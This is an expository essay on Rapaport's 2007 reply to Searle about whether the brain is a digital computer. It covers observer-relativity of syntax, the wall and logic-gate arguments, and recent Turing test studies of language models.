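# William Rapaport's "Searle on Brains as Computers" (2007)

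## What did Searle claim, and what was Rapaport answering?

"Searle on Brains as Computers" is a short article by William J. Rapaport on whether the human brain is a computer, published in spring 2007 in the American Philosophical Association's *Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers*. Rapaport wrote it as a reply, often passage by passage, to John Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the presidential address to the association's Pacific Division in Los Angeles on March 30, 1990. Quotations below are from Rapaport's draft, dated January 28, 2007.

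Searle (1932–2025) was an American philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, best known for arguing that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Rapaport, now an emeritus professor at the University at Buffalo, holds degrees in mathematics, philosophy and computer science and has long defended the view that thinking is a kind of computation. He had already published a 25-page review of Searle's earlier book *Minds, Brains and Science* in the journal *Noûs* in 1988.

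### The terms

Syntax is how symbols relate to one another, regardless of what they mean, and semantics is how they relate to what they mean. In "7 + 5", the position of the plus sign between two numerals is syntactic, while the relation between "7" and the number seven is semantic. Someone who had never seen these numerals before could see where the plus sign is, but could not tell by looking what the "7" stands for.

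A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules, and it is the standard mathematical model of computation. As Searle describes it, the device can rewrite a 0 as a 1 or a 1 as a 0, and can shift the tape one square left or right. Each instruction pairs a condition with an action. Two instructions are enough for a machine that adds one:

- On reading a 1, move one square to the right.
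- On reading a 0, rewrite it as a 1 and stop.

If this machine starts at the left end of a row of three 1s, with 0s beyond them, it stops with four 1s on the tape. More generally, it turns a row of *n* 1s into a row of *n* + 1. Its two instructions are purely syntactic and don't refer to numbers. Calling the result "adding one" requires someone to interpret a row of *n* marks as the number *n*.

That machine can do nothing else. A universal Turing machine is a Turing machine that can run any other Turing machine's program, given that program as input. If its tape holds a coded version of the two instructions, followed by three 1s, it will produce the same result, and it will do something different if the instructions are changed. Rapaport (2018), in *What Is a Computer?*, a survey of attempts to define the word, points out that even the universal machine has only one program of its own, which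 fetches and executes the instructions on its tape. The universal machine is the better model of a laptop because people can program it.

An implementation is something, usually physical, that has the structure an abstract description specifies, as a running computer implements a program. In an example Rapaport adapts from the mathematician David Hilbert, a tavern table serves as the tape, the place settings as the squares and beer mugs as the symbols. The adding machine is then three mugs in a row and a waiter who walks along the table to the first empty place and sets down a fourth. No physical object matches the abstract device perfectly, since that device never makes an error or runs out of tape, so Rapaport asks only for a "physically plausible" implementation. His reply also uses the term "process", which means a program while a machine is executing it, as distinct from the program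 as a text or an abstract object.

### Two arguments, ten years apart

In his Chinese Room thought experiment, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching one batch with another. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back strings of characters that they take for sensible answers to their questions. But he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either, at least not simply because it runs the program. His argument rests on the principle that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was responding to the claim that programs such as those of Roger Schank, a researcher at Yale,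 literally understood the sentences they handled. *The Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed his article with 27 commentaries.

The man in the Chinese Room has symbols in his hands and a rule book that tells him which ones to match. Searle took it for granted that a computer has its symbols in the same straightforward way. By 1990 he thought this was a mistake, and he argued that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. He calls this a different argument from the one he made in 1980, that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and adds, "I should have seen it ten years ago but I did not."

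An "intrinsic" property here is one that a thing has whether or not anyone observes, uses or describes it. Searle's examples are the heart's pumping of blood and a green leaf's photosynthesis. The opposite is an "observer-relative" property, which a thing has only because someone treats or uses it in a certain way. For example, a slip of paper is a banknote only because people take it as money. On Searle's 1990 view, a computer's 0s and 1s are also observer-relative.

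The two arguments are independent, so a philosopher who rejects the Chinese Room must still answer the 1990 address. If the right syntax is all that understanding requires, a brain with no syntax of its own could not understand anything. This is a problem for Rapaport because his theory of syntactic semantics holds that understanding consists in relations among symbols inside the one who understands.

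### Three questions and three labels

Searle begins with a slogan of the time, that the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware, and breaks it into three questions.

Searle says that the mind is not a computer program, and he regards the Chinese Room as having settled the question. He argues that because programs are purely formal and minds have contents, a program by itself cannot constitute a mind. He calls the opposing view, that having a mind is nothing more than having a program, strong AI.

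Searle accepts that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain, a position he calls Weak AI, and he considers it trivially true. He relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which in his wording is that for any algorithm (a step-by-step procedure), some Turing machine can implement it. If we can describe the brain precisely enough as a series of steps, a computer can simulate it, just as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market.

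The question in Searle's title is whether the brain is a digital computer. He treats it as equivalent to asking whether brain processes are computational, and he calls the view that the brain is a digital computer cognitivism. Someone could reject strong AI, granting that there is more to a mind than syntax, and still hold that the brain works by computing over something like sentences in the head. A separate theory would then have to explain how those sentences get their meanings. Searle thought a fairly large number of people held this position. Rapaport defends computationalism, which differs from cognitivism in being about mental processes. It is the view that these processes are computations or can be expressed as computations. A computationalist can allow that the brain also does other things.

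Before attacking cognitivism, Searle presents the case for it, which he calls the "Primal Story". The Church–Turing thesis, together with Turing's theorem that a universal machine can simulate any Turing machine, implies that a universal machine can implement any algorithm. People follow some algorithms consciously, as a schoolchild does in long division, and a machine can go through the same steps without consciousness. Much of what the brain does may therefore be unconscious computation of this kind. If so, researchers can find out how it works by writing programs that match human performance and then looking for psychological evidence that people run the same programs. As for meaning, proof theory (the branch of logic that studies formal derivations) has shown that, within known limits, syntactic relations between sentences can mirror the semantic relations between the propositions they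 express.

Searle complains that the people who told this story treated whether the brain computes as a plain empirical question, like whether the heart is a pump. He asks, "What sort of fact about the brain could constitute its being a computer?"

### The argument

His answer is that no fact could. The first four steps of the summary at the end of Searle's address carry the main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

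1. Textbooks define computation by the manipulation of symbols, that is, syntactically.
2. Physics does not define symbols. Every actual symbol is a physical thing, but no physical feature makes it a symbol, or makes two marks the same symbol.
3. So people do not discover computation in the physics. They assign it, by using, programming or interpreting physical events in a certain way.
4. So nobody could discover that the brain, or anything else, is intrinsically a digital computer, and the claim that it is one has no clear sense.

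Searle's second step uses multiple realizability, the possibility of building the same computation out of different materials, which computer scientists usually see as an advantage. He cites the philosopher Ned Block, who describes logic gates in which 4 volts and 7 volts stand for the two binary digits, and then an equivalent gate made from cats, mice and cheese. Defenders of cognitivism see no problem here, since carburetors can also be made of brass or steel. Searle replies that a carburetor is a device that produces a certain physical effect, and so "nobody says you can make carburetors out of pigeons," whereas people do say this about computers. He takes this as a sign that the pigeons, the cats and the voltages share no physical property that makes them computers, only the fact that somebody could interpret them as computing.

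He also draws a more startling conclusion, universal realizability, which says that every physical object can be described as running every program, or at least some program. People tend to remember this part of the address. When Rapaport restates the argument in his 2018 survey, he ends with "everything is a computer". That makes sense in a survey of what the word "computer" means, but Searle's emphasis is different. He concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result, for example by requiring the right causal relations among a program's states. In his view this would not help cognitivism, because the states would still be computational only relative to somebody's interpretation. A critic who shows only that walls do not run word processors has therefore not answered him. The critic needs to challenge the step from 2 to 3, from "physics does not define symbols"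 to "somebody must assign them".

Searle writes that cognitivism, the view that the brain is a digital computer, "does not get up to the level of falsehood." He means this as a harsher verdict than calling it false. Researchers can test a false hypothesis, such as that the heart is a furnace, and learn from its failure. But if Searle is right, nothing they find in the neurons could count for or against the brain's being a digital computer. People can assign a computational interpretation to anything, so in that sense the brain is a digital computer, as are the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas, and calling the brain one doesn't explain how it produces thought.

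Searle reports that he used to think cognitivism was false as an account of what causes thought, but that he now has trouble stating a version coherent enough to be an empirical thesis at all. He names Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus, who also oppose cognitivism, among those who treat it as a straightforward question of fact, so his objection applies to them too.

The address sets out four difficulties: syntax is not intrinsic to physics; cognitivists commit the homunculus fallacy (explaining a mental ability by tacitly assuming a small agent in the head who already has it); syntax has no causal powers; and the brain does not process information. The argument about physics is the main one, and Searle uses the others to answer possible replies to it. If cognitivists reply that the brain interprets its own states, he asks who inside the brain is doing the interpreting. If they reply that programs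 explain behavior, he answers that only the hardware causes anything. If they reply that brains, unlike storms, really do process information, he answers that this is "simply false" in the cognitive scientist's sense of "information". This last answer fits awkwardly with his insistence elsewhere that cognitivism's problem is not that it is false, and he does not explain the difference.

### The reply

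Rapaport's article was published partly by luck. Introducing Rapaport's Barwise Prize acceptance talk in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), the editor Peter Boltuc recalls that he was short of time when he put together his first issue in the spring of 2007. Rapaport "quite selflessly" gave the newsletter an article that Boltuc believes another venue may have invited. Rapaport's 2018 survey lists the article in volume 6, number 2, pages 4–9. It appeared seventeen years after the work it answers, and many of the works cited in the draft date from the early 1990s, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that parts of the text were written before 2007.

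In the draft, Rapaport takes up Searle's three questions in a different order, beginning with the mind. He agrees that a program does not guarantee mental contents, because nobody may ever run it. He thinks Searle should have asked whether the mind is a process, and that the answer to that question can be yes. He also agrees that the brain can be simulated, but denies that this is as uninteresting as Searle claims. Any description of the brain will be partial, so a simulation will leave things out. Even if simulated weather is not weather, it does not follow that what a simulated brain does is not mental.

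The draft treats the title question less neatly than its abstract does. Rapaport writes, "I, too, reject question 1," because he thinks the real issue is whether mental processes are computational. He also disagrees with Searle about what kind of question they are discussing. He treats the claim that brain processes are computational as a working hypothesis, which research has to settle and no argument from definitions can refute in advance.

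The table follows the published abstract, which Rapaport reprints in his list of publications. Rapaport says Searle calls the claim "meaningless", but Searle's own wording is that it lacks a clear sense.

| Question | Searle | Rapaport |
|---|---|---|
| Is the brain a digital computer? | The question is meaningless | The question is empirical |
| Is the mind a computer program? | No | Yes, on a proper understanding of the question |
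| Can a digital computer simulate the brain's operations? | Yes, trivially | Yes, but not trivially |

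## Is syntax only in the eye of an observer?

Searle's case depends on the inference that because physics does not define symbols, somebody must assign them. Rapaport raises several objections to this inference within a few pages of the 2007 draft, often in only a sentence or two, and he doesn't say how they fit together.

### Relations among the parts

Rapaport takes his definition of syntax, as relations among symbols, from the philosopher Charles Morris and proposes extending it to relations among the parts of any system. One wheel in a clock turns another whether or not anyone is looking, so if that relation counts as syntax, syntax exists in the physical world without an observer.

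Searle can accept the clock, since he says there are no limits, in advance, on the patterns we might discover in nature. An example in Preston's *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, used there for a different purpose, shows where Searle and Rapaport differ. Waterfowl flew in V formation long before there were people to see them, but the shape wasn't a letter then. Rapaport uses "syntax" for the arrangement, and Searle uses it for an arrangement that counts as symbols. So Rapaport's extension is partly a proposal about how to use a word. Under his usage, stomachs and storms have syntax too, so we learn little from "the brain has syntax" until somebody says which syntax it has.

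Still, Searle must give a reason to think that symbols need an observer. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, finds three meanings of "intrinsic" in the 1992 book where Searle reprinted the address almost word for word. An intrinsic property is sometimes one that lower-level properties determine, sometimes one that we can define in physical terms, and most often one that is real rather than "as if". Searle's evidence is that cats, pigeons and voltages share no physical feature that makes them symbols. That evidence concerns whether we can define symbols in physical terms, but his conclusion concerns whether they are real.

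Preston makes a similar point about biology. As far as anyone knows, we can't reduce the functions of hearts and kidneys to pure physics, yet a heart pumps whether or not anyone treats it as a pump, and Searle lists its pumping as intrinsic. So even if symbols can't be defined in physics, it doesn't follow that they exist only for observers. This is a better objection than Rapaport's extended definition because it holds even when the word is used as Searle uses it.

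Rapaport has another reply for readers who keep to that use. Even if it takes an observer to ascribe 0s and 1s to an object, he says, it is a fact about the object that the observer *can* do so, and this was true before anyone discovered it. In his 2018 survey, Rapaport imagines finding a black box in the desert, with a keyboard and a screen, that extraterrestrials may have built to amuse their children with pretty patterns. He grants that if we can accurately describe the box as computing greatest common divisors, then it does compute them, whatever else it does.

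Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, lends this some support but also concedes a good deal to Searle. He agrees that being a computer is a matter of perspective, because we decide to describe some systems in computational terms and not others. But once we have given the description, whether it is true of the system doesn't depend on our interests. The reply leaves open how many objects can be correctly described in 0s and 1s, and Searle thinks that all of them can.

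### Assignment and meaning

Rapaport finds it "very odd" that Searle calls syntax observer-relative, since one would expect that claim about semantics. Searle talks of assigning a role or an interpretation to a physical state, and to assign an interpretation is to assign a meaning. For Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who founded the theory, computation is purely syntactic. Rapaport says interpretation comes in only when we code the inputs and outputs as numbers, which we do only because the standard theory deals with functions from natural numbers to natural numbers. He suggests restating the theory in terms of functions from physical states to physical states, which would leave no interpretation for an observer to assign.

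A single logic gate shows how far this supports his position. The gate has two inputs and one output, each either low (0.2–0.7 volts) or high (1.0–1.5 volts), and its output is high only when both inputs are high. The voltages come from *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021). An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

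| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is the table for AND, and the last column, with its rows in reverse order, is the table for OR. Both tables describe the same circuit.

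Fresco and colleagues call the physical part of such a table, here the first three columns, a "grounding function". It is a hypothesis about the device that a voltmeter could refute, so nobody is free to make it up, but we are free to choose the labels. Rapaport's functions from physical states to physical states are grounding functions, though he doesn't call them that, and he is right that they don't depend on an observer. But they don't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR, which also depends on the coding he has just set aside.

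The coding doesn't always matter. A gate that turns high into low and low into high computes NOT under either coding. If every gate in a circuit computes the same function under both codings, so does the whole circuit.

It can also matter more than the table suggests. Shagrir imagines a nerve cell that receives one signal about brown things and another about cows. It emits 50–100 millivolts when both inputs are above 50, under 25 when both are under 25, and 25–50 otherwise. The cell is an AND gate if we count everything above 50 as 1, and an OR gate if we count everything above 25 as 1. The two descriptions differ in which voltages they group together as one state, not in their labels, since 1 is the higher voltage in both. Rapaport must also choose a grouping before he can list any discrete physical states. He could reply that both groupings are true of the cell, which seems right, but then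 the cell computes both functions. Shagrir thinks the relevant function depends on what the signals represent. On his view, the cell computes AND because it detects brown cows, so meaning helps to fix what a system computes, which Rapaport denies.

Searle anticipates this restatement in the address, where he imagines an opponent who gives up talk of symbols and speaks only of discrete physical states and the transitions between them. He answers that a physical state is a computational state only relative to some role, function or interpretation. Rapaport complains in the survey that this answer repeats the original claim without a new reason, and he has a point. The gate example supplies a reason that Searle didn't give, but only for part of his claim. It shows that which function a circuit computes can depend on a coding, but not that the circuit's regular behavior depends on an observer.

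### Text editors, chairs, groups and silicon

Searle allows that we might find a pattern of events in his brain that matches the running of the text editor vi. He denies that the brain would then be functioning as vi, because that requires an agent to assign the interpretation. Similarly, he says, nature may contain objects shaped like chairs, but none functions as a chair until somebody regards it or uses it as one.

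Rapaport asks what is left to assign once we have established that the brain process implements vi. He says that an implementation of vi on his Macintosh would still be vi even if no one ever used it. This example gives him limited support, because the programmers who wrote vi and the engineers who built the Macintosh had settled what the voltages stood for before he switched it on. Preston says much the same about chairs, many of which are never used but are still chairs because somebody designed them to be. So the unused copy of vi shows that computation doesn't require present use, but computation might still require a past assignment. To find out whether it does, we would need a case where the pattern exists without programmers. Searle's brain example is such a case, but he and Rapaport each just assert their own answer to it.

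Rapaport does better when he rejects the comparison with chairs. Chairs are artifacts, he says, while the notion of a computational process is mathematical, so the proper question is whether we can discover sets, numbers or Abelian groups in nature. A group is a collection of things with a way of combining them that obeys a few rules, such as that combining two members always gives another member and that every member has an inverse that undoes it. In an Abelian group, the order of combination makes no difference. Rapaport's answer is a qualified yes. A finite physical world can't strictly contain numbers and sets, because they are abstract and there are infinitely many of them, but he suggests that groups may be a clearer case. For example, a cubic salt crystal standing on one face looks the same after one, two, three or four quarter-turns about its vertical axis. These four rotations form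 an Abelian group that no one had to assign to the salt. Any two of them in succession amount to one of the four, and a further turn undoes each one.

Rapaport doesn't discuss what the comparison with groups implies for the gate. Mathematicians count a group as the same group when all its members are renamed. Swapping 1 and 0 throughout the table for AND produces the table for OR, so by this standard AND and OR are the same structure under different names. If computations are like groups, the gate has its structure independently of any observer, but it is no longer a fact about the gate that it computes AND rather than OR. A neuroscientist who says that a cell responds to brown *and* cow would want it to be a fact about the cell that it computes AND.

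In his last reply, Rapaport supposes that we come across an alien object and theorize that it is a digital computer. Searle would say that we have only interpreted it as one. Rapaport wonders how else we could discover anything about it. To find out that it is made of silicon, we run physical or chemical tests and rely on a theory that whatever behaves in a certain way is silicon. With a theory of how computers behave, we could test for computing too.

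That is a good answer to the charge that no evidence could bear on the question. But it assumes a theory of computing that doesn't mention observers, and Searle says nobody can have one. The test must also be one that some things fail. Plenty of things aren't silicon, but on Searle's reading of the textbook definition, everything is a digital computer.

### The wall

For example, Searle says that the wall behind his back is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

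Rapaport's 2007 article doesn't discuss Searle's wall example, though it raises a problem for his point about ascription. If 0s and 1s fit the wall in the right pattern, and if their fitting is a fact about the wall, then the wall is running WordStar. Searle concluded that computation depends on an observer, but Rapaport's reply would imply that every large wall is objectively running a word processor.

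Searle doesn't explain how to find WordStar in a wall, but Hilary Putnam published a proof of a related claim in 1988, which depends on the choice of code. Suppose that a run of some program passes through the states A, B, A, C. We record the exact condition of the wall's molecules at four successive moments as *w*1, *w*2, *w*3 and *w*4, and let "A" stand for "*w*1 or *w*3", "B" for *w*2 and "C" for *w*4. The wall has then gone through A, B, A, C under that code.

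In the 2018 survey Rapaport reconstructs Searle's reasoning in five steps:

1. We describe computers in terms of 0s and 1s.
2. So being a computer is a syntactic property.
3. So it is not an intrinsic property of physical objects.
4. So we can ascribe it to any object.
5. So everything is a computer.

Rapaport objects to step 3 by comparing being a computer to having a length. A plank has the same length whether we measure it in inches or centimeters, and an object likewise has the same structure however we describe it. If that structure satisfies the definition of a Turing machine, the object is one. Rapaport complains that Searle keeps insisting that being a computer is more like inches than like length.

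The gate doesn't fit this comparison perfectly, because changing the labels turns AND into OR, while changing from inches to centimeters never makes the longer plank the shorter one. A closer parallel is a thermometer marked upside down, with 0 at the boiling point and 100 at freezing. Its reading rises as the water cools, but the water behaves as before. Rapaport allows for something like this. He admits that an object may have several syntactic structures, so its syntax may not be intrinsic in the sense of being unique, but the object still has each structure.

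Rapaport also finds "some slippage" between steps 3 and 4. Even if syntax isn't intrinsic, it may not follow that every object accepts every syntax. One object that cannot accept one particular syntax would block the argument. He suggests looking for an object that is too small for the syntax, but leaves finding one to the reader. A light switch is an example if we count only its two positions, since it cannot run a program that needs three distinct states. Searle could count the switch's molecules instead, so the dispute is about which codes to allow.

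Rapaport's first answer to step 5 is to accept it as harmless. The axioms for the natural numbers have an intended interpretation (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on), but nobody worries that they also have contorted ones, such as the French names of the numbers in alphabetical order. "The wall runs WordStar" would be a contorted interpretation of a wall. The answer he prefers is that Searle is wrong, because some things are not computers. He can't use the wall behind him to write a letter, post to Facebook or add 2 and 2, and he says that whether something behaves as a computer is an empirical question.

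### Does the user bring the observer back?

Rapaport supports the answer he prefers by quoting the philosopher Frances Egan. She says that people can use a system to add only if the right causal relations hold at a level of detail people can discern. This is why, on her account, people can't use a rock as a calculator, though God could.

This makes computing relative to users again. If the problem with the wall is that we can't tell its molecular states apart, then it computes for a being who can. This also conflicts with the example of the idle copy of vi, which Rapaport used as evidence that use doesn't matter. He concludes only that even if the wall implements WordStar, we couldn't use it as such, which is closer to accepting Searle's conclusion than to denying it.

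Rapaport would do better to treat our failure to use the wall as evidence about the wall. The code for A, B, A, C gives no answer for any keystroke that wasn't part of the original run. Whoever wrote it already knew the run, so the wall supplied only a series of different states. Endicott discusses two requirements that don't involve a user. He proposes that we consider a system whose parts are disposed to interact causally over time, rather than a slice of the wall at one moment. He also reports a referee's suggestion that implementing a program takes causal interaction between the device and a physical store of the program, so a thing may have states that match a program's without implementing it.

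These conditions don't end the argument, because someone who claims that the wall runs a program can extend the code to cover what the wall *would* have done in other circumstances, and it has proved hard to say why such codes are illegitimate. David Chalmers, whom Rapaport also quotes, accepts a modest version of the result. He thinks a pool table implements some simple computations, but probably no interesting ones, such as an algorithm for adding vectors, and that the simple ones do little to explain a game of pool. A computationalist can accept this, since it is much weaker than the claim that every wall runs every program.

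Searle had already conceded that a tighter definition would probably deal with the wall, so answering that example still leaves the gate, where Preston defends him. Preston drops the word "observer", since watching a machine doesn't make it compute. He relies instead on a choice by the machine's designers, who assigned 0 to one kind of electrical state and 1 to another at its lowest level. They could have swapped the two, and Preston knows of nothing comparable in physics, chemistry or biology. Given that history, he thinks there is an objective answer to whether a thing is a computer, just as there is to whether a piece of paper is currency. Natural systems have no such history, so if we come to say that they compute, we will have extended the concept rather than made a discovery.

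Preston improves on Searle by allowing that computers literally compute, but his argument has a gap. He says that without an assignment we couldn't understand or recognize what a device does as computation. That is a fact about us, and it doesn't show that the device wasn't computing before we understood it. The NOT gate also computes the same function under both labellings, so we don't need its history to settle which function it computes.

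Shagrir and Egan have more recently debated what, if anything, determines whether a gate computes AND or OR. In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, a comment on Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Shagrir considers a gate whose output is high when at least one input is high, and connects it to the pressure sensors on an arm in two different ways. In the first arrangement, high voltages signal pressure and the arm moves if either side of its grasping surface detects pressure, which we explain by saying that the gate computes OR. In the second, low voltages signal pressure and the arm moves only if both sides detect it, which we explain by saying that the gate computes AND. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. Egan answers, in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that causal facts are enough, and that once we have specified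 how the gate behaves under the different input voltages, we don't need meaning to determine the function.

Rapaport needs Egan to be right here, because he wants computation to be free of meaning. But whether the arm moves doesn't depend on an observer. Egan's account doesn't require one, and Shagrir's needn't either if the arm's signals represent pressure independently of anyone's interpretation.

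There may also be systems for which no fact settles which of several functions they compute, such as those described in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026). Andre Curtis-Trudel argues that a system has a unique computational identity only relative to a fixed scheme of labels. That makes computation relative to a scheme of labels, but not to an observer. Similarly, a train has one speed relative to the track and another relative to a passing train, whether or not anyone observes it.

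## Is the brain a computer, and would saying so explain anything?

Even if something can compute without anyone interpreting it, we can still ask what we learn about the brain by calling it a computer. Searle wanted to know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and calling it a digital computer doesn't explain how if the stomach is one too.

### A different question

In the 2007 draft, Rapaport responds by asking what it could mean to deny that the brain is a digital computer. It might mean that only part of the brain is one. He allows for this because, following the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, he thinks cognitive science has to find out how much of the brain's activity is computational. Or it might mean that no part of the brain is a computer, which he thinks is wrong because people can work through a program by hand, one instruction at a time.

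Searle can agree about calculating by hand, since he says that when a person consciously follows the steps of a calculation, the program level is "intrinsic to the system" and helps to cause the result. He denies that the brain does anything similar unconsciously, and hand calculation isn't evidence either way about that.

Rapaport's own question is whether mental processes are computational, that is, whether the brain computes some function and, if so, what that function's inputs and outputs are. In understanding language, the input is something a person hears or reads, and the output is a response that is appropriate by the standards of sociolinguistics. In vision, the input is a physical object, and the output may be a remark that identifies it or a movement to pick it up or avoid it. The two abilities have to exchange information, so he expects that solving either problem will require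 solving the other.

In the draft, Rapaport sometimes asks whether the brain computes these functions and sometimes whether the functions are computable, meaning that some algorithm would produce the right outputs. In his 2018 survey, he prefers to define computationalism as the claim that cognition is computable, not necessarily that a brain computes it. Multiplication, for example, is computable, but a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, without the discrete steps of a Turing machine. Rapaport also cites the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who argues that the firing patterns of neurons aren't strings of digits. If Piccinini is right, the brain may not be a digital computer, but Rapaport's thesis could still be true.

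This makes the thesis safer, but also brings it close to a claim Searle accepts, that a computer can simulate the brain. Rapaport is right that even this claim isn't trivial, because we need research to find out whether we can describe something like understanding a sentence precisely enough for a computer to simulate it.

Rapaport distinguishes two kinds of research. Computational philosophy is the study of which aspects of cognition, in any creature or machine, are computable. Computational psychology uses computational methods to study how humans think. He says Searle's arguments count at best against computational psychology. He thereby defends computational philosophy but concedes a good deal, because the people Searle was criticizing wanted to explain human brains.

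### Programs that pass for people

Suppose somebody writes a program that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Rapaport says this would show that intelligence is a computable function, but not that the human brain is a digital computer.

Language models have since passed the test in typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games in which a judge talked to a person and a program side by side. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy 19-year-old interested in internet culture, and 36% of the time without that persona. The judges weren't just guessing, since they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time.

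Five minutes is short, and an experiment without a time limit had the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) found that only one participant mistook an older language model for the human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no limit, and their games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected Finnish judges to detect ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish more often than chance, but of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The judges asked only about five questions each, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage for them, but the results show no sign of one.

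Speech has been harder. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

The results from typed conversations fit Rapaport's language example well. If an appropriate response is one that people accept as human, a program can produce appropriate responses, at least in conversations like these. It is less clear whether that amounts to intelligence. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, and only 12% of their judges asked the kind of knowledge and reasoning questions that Turing had in mind. They also instructed the model, in its persona prompt, not to show wide knowledge. Rapaport has more than typing in mind, since he describes a passing program as one whose effects in the world are indistinguishable from a human's. He also says that none of this explains how a brain holds a conversation.

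### Who follows the rules?

Searle argues that computational psychology can't succeed because, if computing requires a user, somebody has to be using the brain. The user of an ordinary computer is the person at the keyboard. Searle charges that cognitive scientists tacitly put such a person inside the head, which is the homunculus fallacy. For example, the neuroscientist David Marr described vision as a process that turns a flat pattern on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the world, and Searle asks who reads that description.

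A common answer, which Searle takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to replace the clever agent with a team of stupider ones. A machine can multiply six by eight by adding sixes, and add by manipulating binary digits. At the lowest level, its parts only print and erase marks, which takes no intelligence. Searle replies that somebody must still interpret those marks as 0s and 1s.

Rapaport bases his reply on the computer scientist Patrick Hayes's view that computing is a series of switch settings, not rule-following. A Turing machine just changes state, and its program describes the changes. The machine that adds one to a row of 1s doesn't consult its two instructions, any more than a falling stone consults the law of gravity. Rapaport makes an exception for a universal Turing machine, which follows the program on its tape as a person would follow one by hand.

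Hayes makes no such exception. In *Computers don't Follow Instructions*, he says that a processor doesn't read its machine code, and that the code acts on the processor much as the holes in a punched card act on the levers of a loom. Marr's theory then doesn't need a reader either, because nobody has to look at the three-dimensional description if it guides the hand to a cup.

But Searle agrees that a mechanical computer "is not literally following any rules at all". He concludes that it computes only because an outsider interprets it, while Hayes concludes that computing doesn't require anyone to follow rules. Hayes's point therefore shows that the brain doesn't need an agent to read its program, but not that a voltage can be a 1 when nobody counts it as one. Rapaport has to rely on his arguments about syntax and observers to show that.

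Rapaport also argues that Searle himself commits the homunculus fallacy in the Chinese Room, by putting a person in the room and asking whether that person understands Chinese. In Rapaport's view, the whole system understands, just as a person, rather than some part of the person's brain, understands language. Hayes similarly says that Searle has cast himself as the processor and reduced the rest of a complex system to a few rules.

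This may be a good objection to the Chinese Room, but "homunculus fallacy" is the wrong name for it. The man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle isn't using him to explain how anyone does. If Searle makes a mistake here, it is inferring that the whole lacks understanding because one part lacks it.

In an email debate that Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*, Hayes goes further than Rapaport needs to and argues that the man in the room isn't running the program at all, because he can decide to take a nap, whereas a computer's program causes it to keep going. Ned Block answers that deciding to obey the rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that obeys them. The psychologist Stevan Harnad imagines an abacus with a single bead and sees no difference between a finger moving the bead and a motor moving it.

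Block and Harnad have the better case. Computationalists say that the material doesn't matter, so it would be odd for them to allow logic gates made of cats but rule out people. Rapaport would have a particular problem if he accepted Hayes's stronger claim, because his own tavern example uses a waiter to implement a Turing machine.

### Nails, planets and stomachs

Cognitive scientists ask how the visual system computes the shape of an object from its shading. Searle says they might as well ask how a nail computes the distance it will travel into a board, given the hammer's blow and the density of the wood. In his view neither computes anything, though it can be useful to describe them as if they did.

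Rapaport says that a nail and the solar system both compute. He admits that the nail may not be an ideal case, but calls it a nice example of analog computation, which works with continuous quantities instead of separate symbols. He adds that, on Hayes's view, the solar system computes certain mathematical functions.

That seems to revive Searle's complaint. If nails and planets compute, stomachs presumably do too, and the brain is a computer only in the sense that a stomach is. Rapaport's question about inputs and outputs helps answer this complaint. A stomach doesn't turn questions into answers, so saying that the brain computes appropriate answers distinguishes it from a stomach.

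But the word "computes" adds very little to that claim. Rapaport leaves it to psychology to say what the inputs and outputs are, and we already know from ordinary conversation that people turn questions into answers. "The brain computes the answers" explains something only if it gives some information about what happens in between.

Saying that the brain is a computer can explain something if the claim names an algorithm. Searle's multiplying machine gets six times eight by adding sixes. Another machine might look up the answer in a stored table. Both compute the same function, but the adding machine should take much longer to work out six times eighty than six times eight, while the other machine need not. Searle mentions reaction times as the kind of evidence cognitive scientists look for, so a hypothesis about the brain's algorithm can fail a test even if it predicts every output correctly.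 It's hard to see what a similar hypothesis about a nail would add to the mechanics of hammering. This answers the objection about the stomach better than the appeal to inputs and outputs does, but it belongs to computational psychology, the part of the field that Rapaport was willing to leave open to criticism.

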